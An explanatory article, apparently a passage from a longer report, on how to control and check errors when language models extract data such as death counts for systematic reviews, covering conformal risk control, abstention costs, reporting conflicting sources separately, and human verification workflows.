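The guarantee also holds only on average, over both the new case and the choice of calibration data (see the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). A team that draws an unusually easy set of 200 fields can end up with a threshold that lets through more than 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images and a target of missing 10% of each polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points,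 so it must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

### Errors among the values that readers see

In the worked example, the 5% is a share of all 200 fields. If the system releases 100 values and leaves 100 fields blank, the 9 permitted errors are 9% of the values the reader sees. If it releases only 40 values, the same 9 errors are 22.5%. It would be true to say that the system "controlled the error rate at 5%", but nearly all readers would misread the 5% as a share of the released values.

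The original method of Angelopoulos and colleagues requires that a stricter threshold never increase the measured risk. Selective risk, the error rate among released values, doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose the system releases 20 values, one of them wrong, for a selective risk of 5%. If a stricter threshold removes ten correct values and keeps the wrong one, selective risk rises to 10%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a risk measure can rise in this way, their method can miss its target by any amount.

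*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) includes a version of conformal risk control for selective risk. It assigns a loss of 1 to a released wrong value, 0 to a released right value, and the target risk, here 0.05, to a withheld value. The average loss is at most 0.05 exactly when selective risk is at most 0.05. If 100 of 200 values are released and 9 of them are wrong, the total loss is 9 + 100 × 0.05 = 14, and the average of 0.07 misses the target. If 5 are wrong, the total is 10, and the average of 0.05 meets it.

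The drawback is that the guaranteed limit on selective risk is higher than the target. The gap depends on how far the cut-off moves when one checked field is removed from the calibration set. With 200 fields and a 5% target, each place the cut-off moves in the confidence ranking adds about 0.95 percentage points to the limit. If the largest such move averages two places, the limit is about 6.9%. The cut-off is stable when the confidence score ranks right values well above wrong ones, but may not be when the score separates them poorly.

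*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two older ways to handle such losses. The first assigns each field the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. For selective risk, this treats every right value as if the system had withheld it, so no threshold can pass. The second adjusts the average error curve, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of very large calibration sets.

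Errors can also accumulate when a system works in stages, for example by finding the trial report, then the table row, then the number. If each stage is right 90% of the time and the stages fail independently, all three are right only 0.9³ = 72.9% of the time. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) tested a three-stage system that finds names in news text, links them to a database and classifies them. With a separate 90% guarantee for each stage, all three stages met their limits in 86.5% of cases. Calibrating on the worst stage's score in each case raised this to 96.4%. The remaining failures all came from the hardest fifth of cases, where the rate was 82%, which shows that an average guarantee can hold while difficult documents do much worse.

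### A trial on drug labels and radiology reports

Shrestha and Kim (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, applied a related method to medical documents. GPT-4.1 extracted entities such as drugs, conditions and adverse events from 1,000 US FDA drug labels. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick also extracted findings from 100 chest X-ray reports. Each entity's confidence score was the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They used half the entities for calibration, choosing the lowest confidence threshold that kept the error rate among accepted entities within the target, then tested it on the other half.

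On the drug labels, another model judged 97.7% of 110,664 entities fully correct. A single threshold with a 5% target therefore accepted everything. A 1% target rejected everything, because no threshold could bring the error rate that low. With a separate threshold for each section of the label and a 5% target, the results varied widely:

| Section of the label | Entities | Rejected | Accuracy of accepted entities |
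|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse reactions | 63,442 | 0% | 98.7% |
| Indications and usage | 34,895 | 0% | 97.9% |
| Drug interactions | 7,251 | 59.8% | 94.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | 41.5% | 96.6% |
| Use in children | 1,954 | 100% | none accepted |

The radiology reports were harder, and an entity had to match the doctors' annotations exactly to count as correct. At a 5% target, the method rejected every entity from both models. At 10%, it rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's entities and 19.6% of Llama's. Shrestha and Kim attribute the gap to Llama's more informative confidence scores, but Llama's entities were also correct more often before filtering, at about 85% compared with 80%.

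Neither model met the 10% error target on the test half. Among accepted entities, the error rate was 12.4% for GPT-4.1 and 13.0% for Llama. Shrestha and Kim describe their thresholds as guaranteed, but their rule has no correction like the 1/(n + 1) term, and a threshold that only just meets the target on one set of data will often miss it on the next. They also divided the data by entity, so entities from the same report could fall in both halves. New reports might have produced more errors.

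### When a target is out of reach

Some reliability targets can be met only by leaving many fields empty, however good the statistical method. The invented model got 28 of 100 values wrong. Suppose a team wants a selective risk of at most 10%. In the best case, where the system withholds only wrong values, it must still withhold at least 20 of them, which leaves 8 errors among 80 values. The model's actual confidence scores cannot meet the target at all, because even its most confident group is 20% wrong.

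If a share μ of all values is wrong and the target error rate among released values is α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of fields. Kotte (2026) derives this minimum in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* and uses it to explain when guarantees fail. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with six openly available models and targets from 5% to 20%. To pass, a combination had to keep the error among released outputs within the target with 90% probability over the draw of calibration data, which is stricter than meeting the target on average. Depending on the statistical bound, 51 to 80 of the combinations passed. In the main run, no passing combination exceeded its target on the test data.

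Most failures came from high error rates. On one set of questions, the models answered wrongly 80% of the time, so meeting a 10% error target would require abstaining on at least 78% of them. On a task closer to evidence extraction, filling named fields in a structured record, the average error was only 3.3% and nearly every combination passed without any abstention. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Current systems would make fewer errors, so their minimum abstention rate would be lower. The formula for that minimum applies to any model, and a team can estimate the error rate, μ, from a modest sample of checked answers before deciding whether a target is realistic.

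### When new documents differ from the checked ones

The argument for the guarantee assumed that the next field was equally likely to be any of the 201, which statisticians call exchangeability. This assumption fails if a team calibrates on recent journal articles and then runs the system on scanned regulatory files from the 1980s, where wrong readings are more common at every level of confidence. It can also fail less noticeably when the calibration fields come from only a few articles. Two hundred fields from ten articles share ten layouts and ten sets of authors, so they give much less information about the next article than fields from 200 articles would.

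Kotte's tests show how large the effect can be. In the three-stage system, thresholds that guaranteed 90% on news text achieved 65% on Twitter posts and 59% on Wikipedia. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 cases. The new datasets had error rates of 40% to 84% before filtering, so part of this failure was due to their difficulty rather than the change of documents.

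Defenders of thresholds have several answers. The simplest is to recalibrate by checking a sample of the new documents and setting a threshold for each type of document and field, as Shrestha and Kim recommend. This restores the guarantee but multiplies the number of fields that people must check.

A system can also keep adjusting the threshold as people check released values. With documents in date order, Kotte found that a fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, while an adjusted one missed it in 1. Adjustment did not help with transfers between datasets, where the threshold still missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. These figures need some caution because the update rule, as printed, lowers the threshold when errors run high, when it should raise it. The rule also counts withheld values as error-free, so it controls the error rate over all fields, and the rate among released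 values can be much higher.

Kotte also tested a monitor that releases values only while the accumulated evidence shows that selective risk is within the target. It never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers, and where the target was feasible, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But it also requires feedback on whether the withheld values were correct. Kotte proves that feedback on released values alone cannot guarantee that risk stays within the target if there is no limit on how documents may change. A review team would therefore need people or another reliable check to verify the withheld values too.

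### What empty fields cost

Blank fields can harm a meta-analysis, although Chow's rule scores them as 0, as if they were harmless. Fields left blank at random would make the pooled estimate less precise without biasing it, but fields that are hard to extract are unlikely to be a random sample. Shrestha and Kim's method discarded everything about use in children and much of the material on interactions and contraindications. In the radiology reports, it also rejected every finding that the reporting doctors had described as uncertain. The filtered output would therefore make the evidence look more clear-cut than it is in the documents.

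Suppose ten trials each have 100 treated patients and 100 controls, and 20 controls die in every trial. In six trials, 10 treated patients die, and the articles give the count in the main table. In the other four, 20 treated patients die, and the investigators report the count only in an appendix, perhaps because the result disappointed them. Across all ten trials, 140 treated patients and 200 controls died, a risk ratio of 0.70. If a cautious system leaves the four appendix counts blank, the remaining trials give 60 deaths against 120, a ratio of 0.50. Every value the system released is right, so its selective risk is zero, but the estimated reduction in deaths is 50% instead of 30%.

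A less cautious system might have filled in all four fields, misread one as 12, and recorded 132 deaths against 200. That gives a ratio of 0.66, which is much closer to the truth. A worse error, such as swapping the two groups in a single trial, could do more damage than a blank. But the example shows that the table with the fewest errors may not give the most accurate pooled result.

One response is to penalize blanks. If an empty field loses c points, the system should answer when p − (1 − p)L > −c, which lowers the threshold from L/(1 + L) to (L − c)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and c = 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.5. But c is hard to choose because the harm from one blank depends on which other fields are missing and why. A more practical response is to keep the withheld values in a separate column and pool the data with and without them. In the example, the gap between 0.50 and 0.66 would show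 reviewers that the result depends on the difficult trials, which are the ones to read by hand.

Conflicts between sources make the problem worse if the system treats them as low confidence. They seem to be common in reports of deaths, so abstaining on every one could leave many death counts blank. In the running example, the system would drop the adult trial, even though 12 and 14 deaths are both well below the 20 assumed for the control group.

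## The case for reporting conflicting sources separately

A table can keep the adult trial without choosing between 12 and 14 deaths by giving both counts, each with its source. Supporters of separate reporting consider the disagreement a finding. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that turns research papers into recommendations. The system displays contradictions instead of averaging or overriding them because, the paper argues, contradictions show practitioners that the literature is contested and that acting on a single study would be risky.

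Merging also destroys information, because a reader who has only 13 cannot recover the original counts of 12 and 14 and has no reason to ask the investigators which is right. A reader who has both counts can ask, average them or take the higher figure. Suppose a hospital will stop using the drug if more than 13 in 100 treated adults die. The registry count is below that limit and the article count is above it. With only the merged figure, the hospital would keep using the drug without learning that one of its two sources supports stopping.

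The right source can also depend on a decision that the extractor has no information about. A regulator may have to use figures it can trace to an audited file, while a doctor treating a ten-year-old may care more about the trial in children than about either adult count. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging the knowledge of separate AI agents, stores a conflict as a link between two claims, each with its context, without choosing between them. In its example, one agent publishes a rule that companies must delete customer data after two years, and the protocol links it to an existing rule that it contradicts.

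Disagreement can also lead to new explanations. In *Building an Atlas of Social Experiments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) predict an experiment's result from similar earlier experiments. When the predicted and actual results point in opposite directions, they ask a language model what conditions could explain both. In one case, the effect of a candidate's age changed direction depending on other conditions, and the model proposed an explanation that experts had not identified but judged plausible. Only a new experiment could confirm that explanation, but averaging the opposing effects might have hidden the pattern.

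### Five kinds of disagreement

Not every disagreement calls for separate reporting. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, introduced a Google benchmark of 458 questions, each with about nine web search results. Two annotators labelled the relationship between the sources and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the label. The benchmark, CONFLICTS, has five categories, each with an expected response:

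- No conflict (161 questions): the sources agree, though perhaps in different detail, such as "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" for the Titanic's departure. The system should answer directly, without expressing doubt.
- Complementary information (115): the answers differ but can all be true. Whether public transport is faster than driving, for example, depends on the city. The system should combine the answers without presenting them as a debate.
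- Conflicting opinions or research outcomes (115): the sources take incompatible positions, for example on whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. The system should describe the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally.
- Outdated information (62): the answer has changed over time, as with the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage. The system should give the newest answer and may mention older ones.
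- Misinformation (5): at least one source is probably wrong. One web page gave the date of a television season's last episode as its release date. The system should ignore the error and answer from reliable sources.

When sources conflict because one is outdated or wrong, Cattan and colleagues think the model should resolve the conflict rather than report both answers. They count a response that lists both dates for the television season as a failure, even though it cites a source for each.

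They tested models with four prompts. A plain prompt asked for an answer with citations. A two-step prompt had the model name the type of conflict and then answer, and a one-step prompt asked for both together. The fourth prompt gave the model the correct type. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on, the percentages of responses that followed the expected behaviour were:

| Category | Plain prompt | One step | Two steps | Told the type |
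|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2 | 69.8 | 73.3 | 87.9 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 78.8 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| No conflict | 78.4 | 71.0 | 74.7 | 90.1 |

With the plain prompt, the model failed on nearly two thirds of the questions that called for separate reporting. When it failed, it typically gave only one viewpoint, or gave several with a strong bias towards one. The sources still supported about 96% of the factual sentences the model wrote with this prompt, so a response can hide a dispute even when each sentence is accurate.

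Naming the conflict before answering doubled the score on disputed questions but lowered it on questions where the sources agreed. Models often failed on the questions without a conflict by hedging, so a system that looks for disagreement may report disagreement that does not exist. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded the responses and could have favoured its own style, although its grades matched human judgement on 89% of a sample of 100.

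Telling the models the correct type raised their overall scores by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 9 for the two-step prompt. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in identifying the type. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated that part of the test on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the correct type for 70.0%, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting the newer model reason for longer lowered its accuracy to 66.7%.

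Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. These models chose correctly among the five categories 50% to 67% of the time. All 11 did worse when the researchers replaced the choice with a series of yes/no questions. One model, Jev 1.13, tended to answer yes when asked whether all the sources could be correct, even on disputed topics. It labelled 89 of the 102 disputes as complementary information, so a system that relied on it would have failed to report conflicting sources separately in most of the cases that needed it.

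### Testing whether a conflict is real

Short extracts can make compatible sources look contradictory. Cattan and colleagues found that search snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. To check whether 12 and 14 deaths really conflict, reviewers can compare six features of the two counts:

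- Population: one count may leave out adults from a hospital that withdrew from the trial.
- Dose: one source may combine two dose groups that the other lists separately.
- Time point: one count may stop at day 60.
- Outcome definition: one source may count every death and the other only deaths that doctors attributed to the disease.
- Analysis set: one count may cover everyone assigned to the drug and the other only those who took at least one dose.
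- Setting: one count may include only deaths in hospital.

Because both sources use a denominator of 100, a difference in population or analysis set is less likely but still possible. A difference between the sources can explain the gap only if it would make the registry's count lower. An earlier cutoff in the registry, such as day 60, could do so. If instead the article stopped counting at day 60 and the registry at day 90, the conflict would be harder to explain, because 14 adults cannot have died by day 60 if only 12 had died by day 90.

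Hossain, Jennifer and colleagues (2026), in *BioDivergence*, offer a finer set of categories for pairs of claims from biomedical abstracts. Applied to the drug example, they would work as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Both claims can be true without tension | The article gives 14 deaths and the registry gives 86 survivors |
| Direct contradiction | The claims are incompatible under the same conditions | 12 and 14 deaths among the same adults by the same day |
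| Contextual contradiction | A known difference in conditions explains the disagreement | The registry stopped counting at day 60 |
| Underspecified apparent contradiction | A missing detail prevents a judgement | The registry does not give its cut-off day |
| Evidence insufficiency | The evidence is too weak for a confident judgement | Two tiny pilot trials point in opposite directions |
| Unresolved scientific controversy | Many studies repeatedly disagree | Large trials of the drug keep giving opposite results |

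The underspecified category is particularly useful for extraction because reviewers can see from it which missing detail to look for. When the text does state a concrete difference that explains the disagreement, annotators should prefer "contextual contradiction" to "direct contradiction" under the annotation rules.

The benchmark contains 11,865 pairs of claims. Mistral 7B, a small general model, chose the labelled category for 55% of 842 test pairs, and a model trained for the task did so for 69%. Explaining a disagreement was harder. On an earlier version of the test, the trained model named the main reason in 56% of cases, while always naming the most common reason would have scored 55%. These scores are weak evidence about accuracy, because another small language model supplied most of the labels and only two categories, no conflict and contextual contradiction, had enough examples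 for reliable scoring. A third model, which labelled 1,000 pairs without seeing the abstracts, agreed with the existing labels 64% of the time.

He and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Natural Language*, make comparing conditions a strict rule. Their formal language, Lara, lets researchers declare claims, evidence and objections, and a program then works out which claims stand. In their example, "method A is better than B" and "method A is not better than B" contradict each other only if the methods, the measure and the setting all match, in which case the program marks both claims "contested". When the settings differ, both claims can remain "justified", but the program leaves an open question about whether they are comparable and requests an experiment that tests both methods in one setting.

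This rule depends on consistent, specific labels. If one person enters the registry's time point as "day 90" and another enters the article's as "three months", an exact comparison treats them as different settings and misses a real conflict. If both write "follow-up", counts taken at different times appear to conflict. He and Liu leave this judgement to researchers and encoded their own examples by hand.

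*MELD* reverses this order. It records any contradiction, whatever the context, and leaves for later the question of whether both claims apply in the same setting. This will flag more apparent conflicts, but it seems safer for evidence extraction because a labelling mistake cannot hide a real conflict.

A system can also miss conflicts earlier, when it selects which claims to compare. The system in *Too much evidence, too little time* compares two claims only if their similarity score is at least 0.5 and below 0.8, and treats pairs that score higher as duplicates. Two sentences that differ only in a number, such as "12" versus "14", would probably score above 0.8, so a system that extracts numbers would need to compare the values directly.

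### A record with one row per source

After these checks, the record for the 90-day deaths field could look like this. The locations and the count for children are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Source | Value | Exact location | Directness | Reason for any difference | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult trial, registry entry | 12 of 100 | Results, deaths table, drug column | Direct | Unknown; same adults, day and definition as the article | In conflict |
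| Adult trial, journal article | 14 of 100 | Page 6, outcomes table, row "Death by day 90" | Direct | Unknown; same adults, day and definition as the registry | In conflict |
| Adult trial, conference abstract | None | Full text searched | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not reported |
| Trial in children, journal article | 3 of 80 | Page 5, safety table, drug column | Indirect: different population | Different study | Indirect evidence |

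The source column lists the study as well as the document, so that a later user does not count the first three rows as three trials. The location lets a checker find each number without rereading the document. "Unknown" is a useful entry under the reason for a difference because it shows that someone looked for an explanation and found none.

Both rows can stay after the conflict is resolved. Suppose the investigators reply that they learned of two deaths after posting the registry results. The registry row's status would change to "superseded", with that reason recorded in the row, and the article row's status would change to "reported". A summary could then give only the article's figure of 14, as the CONFLICTS guidelines recommend for outdated information, and a reader who finds 12 in the registry could still see why the summary does not use it.

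While the conflict remains open, a one-sentence summary should preserve it:

| Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|
| By day 90, 12 of 100 treated adults had died according to the registry and 14 of 100 according to the journal article, for reasons not yet known. | By day 90, about 13 of 100 treated adults had died, with fewer deaths among children. |

No source contains 13 of 100. The bad summary also compares the adults with children from another trial, as if the groups differed only in age. "Between 12 and 14 of 100" would be better than 13 but could still mislead, because readers may take it for a margin of error. The 95% interval for the underlying death rate is far wider, roughly 8.5% to 22% for a single count of 14 deaths in 100.

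Software can catch the invented number by checking that every figure in the summary appears in one of the rows. Lara goes further by letting writers insert a stored value into a sentence, so the number always matches the record. Neither method would catch a summary that gave only the 14. To catch that, an evaluator has to compare the summary with the whole record. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) uses a similar check, testing whether a model's verdict on each document, its assessment of the conflict and its final response are consistent.

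### Several reports of one study

Human reviewers already face this problem when a trial produces several documents. In the Cochrane handbook's chapter on collecting data, Li and colleagues tell reviewers to link reports of the same study using details such as registration numbers, authors, locations, treatments, numbers of participants and dates. Without that step, reviewers could count the registry entry and the article as two trials with 26 deaths among 200 adults, when there was only one trial of 100 adults.

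The chapter also advises against discarding a report without examining it carefully, since it may contain information missing from the main article. Reviewers can extract each report separately and combine the results later, or enter all the reports on one form. Separate extraction takes more work but preserves the disagreement. With a single form, the person filling it in may enter 14 without recording the 12.

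Cochrane practice combines separate reporting with conflict resolution. Reviewers may keep a record for each report of a study, but they count the study once in the analysis, and statistical pooling requires a single value for it. A system could likewise store every source row and mark which value the analysis uses and why. If the conflict is unresolved, reviewers can run the analysis once with each value.

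### False balance

Critics object that giving each source an equal row can make weak evidence look as strong as better evidence. Suppose that in one trial 160 of 1,000 treated adults die, compared with 200 of 1,000 controls, a risk ratio of 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.97). In a second trial, 5 of 20 treated adults die, compared with 4 of 20 controls, a risk ratio of 1.25 (95% interval 0.39 to 4.0). A summary that reads "one trial found fewer deaths and another found more" is misleading, because the small trial's interval contains the whole of the large trial's. The two results are compatible, and the small trial adds very little evidence.

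The CONFLICTS guidelines do little to prevent this, because they call for a neutral summary of each side of conflicting research but not for a judgement of which side has better evidence. Cattan and colleagues count a strong bias towards one perspective as an error, so a grader could penalise a response that rightly gave more weight to the stronger studies.

Counting sources is not a good remedy either. In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to score support for nine explanations of superconductivity in almost 18,000 highly cited papers. Papers on one family of materials, the cuprates, dominated the literature, so a combined count would have favoured explanations suited to cuprates. They therefore also examined each family separately, and they warn that an explanation supported by fewer papers is not necessarily wrong.

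Separate reporting can meet the objection if each row also gives the study's size, its interval and the reviewers' judgement of its quality, and if the summary puts the strongest evidence first. Someone must then judge the evidence, so separate reporting is less neutral than its supporters sometimes suggest. But a reader who disagrees with the judgement can still see the results it applied to.

### Tables too long to use

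A review of 30 trials with 40 fields each has 1,200 cells. With three reports per trial, a full record has 3,600 source rows, and few people will read them all. To shorten it, the review can show one line per cell and expand only the cells where the sources disagree. If they disagree in 10% of cells, the reader sees 1,080 single lines and 120 cells with three rows each, or 1,440 lines in total.

However, some fields in the table will have more disagreements than others. If the 59% rate of discrepant death reporting that Strikić and Pranić found in COVID-19 trials held here, the deaths field would expand in about 18 of the 30 trials. It would then be the longest part of the table, and arguably readers should spend their time there because deaths are among the most important outcomes. Experiments would need to test whether readers read the extra rows and use them well.

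Software could shorten the table further by collapsing conflicts that it classifies as outdated or complementary. Classification costs little. Khatri and colleagues paid $3.65 per thousand questions for Gemini 3.8 Flash and at most $0.41 for the decision models. Accuracy is a bigger problem, because even Gemini 3.8 Flash misidentified the type of conflict in three out of ten cases. A collapsed line should therefore still show that the sources differ and let the reader open the rows beneath it.

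## The case for human checking, and how people handle uncertain results

A record that lists both 12 and 14 deaths helps reviewers only if each number appears in the source listed beside it. People who favour human checking think that no confidence score can yet guarantee this for values that affect a conclusion. Shrestha and Kim's thresholds missed their error target on radiology reports, and the invented model from the first section made many of its errors at its highest confidence. People who hold this view accept that a score can help decide what a person checks first, but they think a person should still compare every value that affects a conclusion with its source.

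### What review organisations ask for

In October 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE), four organisations that publish evidence reviews, set out a common position on AI. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) allows review authors to use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result and should use AI with human oversight. They should also report any use that makes or suggests judgements, which includes extracting numbers from a study. For each such use, they should name the tool and its version, justify the choice and describe any steps they took to verify the output.

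Flemyng and colleagues don't specify how much oversight is enough. They ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much error is acceptable, so a quick map of a research field could get lighter checks than a review that supports a dosing guideline. They also give an example of AI adding a check. In rapid reviews, one person often screens abstracts alone, with an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, and a model acting as a second reviewer could lower that risk.

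The joint position draws on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of three guidance papers by more than 30 authors. In April 2026, Thomas and Hair presented the current version, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, to a committee of the US National Academies that is updating its standards for systematic reviews. Before adopting a tool, reviewers should ask what it is for, what data its developers trained and tested it on, how well it performs, whether the team can use it properly, and what its terms and documentation allow. They then decide whether to use it, use it with safeguards, or not use it. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, lists reasons to consider rejecting a tool, such as a lack of published validation in a relevant context, or no way for users to monitor or audit its outputs.

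RAISE distinguishes validating a tool, which means showing that it performs well enough for a particular review, from verifying an output, which means checking whether that output is correct. Thomas and Hair give data extraction as an example of work that needs validation within the review, and text drafting as an example of work that needs human verification. The guidance also calls for human oversight and sets no accuracy level at which a team could stop checking, so testing a tool on a sample of a team's own studies does not clearly permit the team to release the remaining values unchecked. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on what counts as good enough. Cochrane is studying tools for screening and extraction, and is assessing each use of AI within a tool on its own merit.

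A stricter proposal appeared in August 2026. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, divide fields into three classes according to how much an error could affect the review:

| Class of field | Examples | What a model may do | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Country, study design, type of treatment | Fill in the field | Verify it quickly |
| Interpretive | Theme, mechanism, barrier to use | Suggest an entry | Code the field and reconcile the two |
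| Critical quantitative | Sample size, number of events, effect estimate, follow-up time | Propose a value with supporting text | Confirm it against the line or page in the source |

In the running example, the death counts and the day each source stopped counting are critical, so under ARISMA a person would have to confirm all of them, whatever confidence the model gave. Moghaddam and Alipour base the rule on earlier tests with randomised trials, in which some models extracted group sizes accurately but got only 24% to 56% of means and standard deviations right. They refined the proposal in interviews with 21 researchers and information specialists. It has no official standing, and review organisations do not have to follow it.

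The classes also have a weakness, because Moghaddam and Alipour treat the population label as descriptive, so a person would check it only briefly. If a model labelled the trial in children as a trial in adults, the trial's deaths would enter the wrong analysis even though a person had confirmed the count. A team could avoid this by treating any field that decides whether a study enters a calculation as critical.

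### How often people get it wrong

In the traditional workflow, two people read each document and fill in the form separately. They compare their entries and resolve the differences, often with a third person's help. This is expensive and still leaves many errors. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, cite error rates of 17.7% for single extraction and 14.5% for double extraction.

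The second figure is surprisingly high. If two people each made errors in 17.7% of fields, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 3.1% of fields. Comparing their entries would reveal nearly all the other errors. The much higher observed rate suggests that people tend to make the same mistakes or settle some disagreements wrongly. Some of the recorded errors may also be matters of interpretation.

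*Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (Cinar, Ozkose and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that recorded disagreements between its human reviewers. Two trained reviewers extracted data from each of 536 papers on COVID-19 simulations, and on average the pairs agreed on 74% of entries. If every field had one right answer, at least one reviewer was wrong in each of the other 26%, so the reviewers' average error rate was at least 13%. Many of the fields called for judgement, such as whether a paper explicitly stated its model's purpose. Reviewers would probably agree more often on death counts, which they only need to copy.

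### A model as the second extractor

The first way to save labour is to replace one of the two people with a model. Jensen and colleagues tested this on 11 trials of exercise programmes for preventing falls. Two researchers each asked ChatGPT-4o the same 22 questions about every trial, which gave 484 answers, and compared these with values that two human extractors had agreed on. They judged 92.4% of the answers correct, 5.2% false, and the rest incomplete or missing. This met the standard they had set in advance for a second reviewer, of at least 80% correct and less than 10% false. Entering the questions took 3.5 hours, whereas the human extraction took 25 to 30 hours.

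Jensen and colleagues compare the model's 5.2% error rate with human error rates of 14.5% and 17.7%, but the comparison is loose. The human rates come from a different study with different fields, and the 5.2% leaves out incomplete or missing answers. Answers counted as correct even if they included false information that the question had not asked for. However, the researchers would have counted the model as wrong wherever it was right and the agreed human value was wrong. The 3.5 hours exclude the time a team would need to compare the model's answers with a person's and resolve the differences.

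Other models and documents gave worse results. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested Llama 3 70B at the UK Health Security Agency on 24 public health studies, from randomised trials to interviews and simulations. Two reviewers judged whether each of 173 extractions would be usable if the model were one reviewer and a person the other. They accepted 68%, although only 42% were free of error and 21% had major errors. Acceptance was 92% for the study's objective and setting but 50% for its outcomes.

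Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, found the same pattern in 36 sepsis trials. ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted 82% to 92% of background fields without error, but only 28% to 81% of outcome fields. The gap matters because reviewers pool the outcome fields. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

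A second extractor is valuable because disagreements show which cells to recheck. Suppose a person and a model each get 10% of a 1,200-cell table wrong, and their errors are independent. Exactly one of them will be wrong in 216 cells, and both will be wrong in 12. Comparing the two versions reveals every error except where both give the same wrong value, so someone must reread up to 228 cells. This calculation is optimistic because a badly laid out table may cause both to err on the same cells. Replacing one of two human extractors with a model also saves only one person's reading, since the other must still extract everything.

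### A model first, with a person verifying

The third workflow, in which the model fills in the whole table and a person compares each value with its source, saves more. Cinar and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Gerald Gartlehner's team, covering 63 studies, in which people working with Claude extracted data with 91% accuracy and people working alone with 89%. The difference is small, but the result suggests that a team can have the model extract the data first without losing accuracy.

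However, this workflow lacks the main safeguard of the other two. It has only one version of the table, so the checker can't use disagreements between versions to find errors. If the model gets 120 of 1,200 cells wrong, a checker who catches 80% of the errors leaves 24, and a checker who catches half leaves 60. The number left depends on how carefully the checker reads, which few teams measure.

The type of error also affects how long checking takes. In Oami and colleagues' tests with the standard prompt, 73% to 93% of the errors in outcome fields were values in the article that the model had missed. A checker can confirm a number in seconds if the model gives its location, but confirming that a cell should be empty means searching the entire article, which is most of the work of extracting the value.

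Even careful checkers may disagree about what counts as an error. Oami and colleagues had two people independently judge each extraction against the reference standard. For outcome fields, the two checkers agreed in 76% to 87% of cases, depending on the model, about whether the model had made an error. A team with a single checker would not have seen these disagreements.

### Checking only the doubtful values

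A team can reduce the work further by checking only the values that look doubtful. *meta-pipe* (Lin and Yeh, 2026) describes an open-source system built this way, which takes a review from the literature search to a draft manuscript. Claude models screen the papers and extract the data, and conventional statistical software pools them. The system copies effect estimates directly from the statistical output into the manuscript, which prevents the models from changing them. People define the question, resolve screening disagreements, choose the type of analysis and judge the certainty of the evidence.

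For extraction, the system checks whether values fall within a plausible range and are consistent with one another, and the model gives each value a confidence score. People then review the flagged items. Lin and Yeh state that the scores are uncalibrated and are used only to prioritize checking. They warn that the model may read the wrong table, confuse patients assigned to a treatment with those who completed it, or misidentify a trial's main outcome. These mistakes tend to produce plausible numbers. In the running example, a range check would accept 12, 14 or the control group's 20 as the number of deaths among 100 treated adults.

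Checking the values with the lowest confidence first can still miss many errors. The invented model's 100 values include 28 errors: 9 among the 20 values at 0.60 confidence, 9 among the 30 at 0.80, and 10 among the 50 at 0.95. A person with time for 20 checks would find 9 errors by starting with the lowest scores, compared with an average of 5.6 by choosing at random. The 80 unchecked values would still contain 19 errors, a rate of 24%. Ten of those errors would be at 0.95 confidence, so a person working up from the lowest scores would reach them last.

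A team can measure this problem by also checking a random sample of the unflagged values. If 10 of 50 are wrong, the team knows it cannot release the rest. But even if all 50 are right, the true error rate could be about 6%, because a random sample of 50 from a table with that rate would contain no errors roughly 5% of the time.

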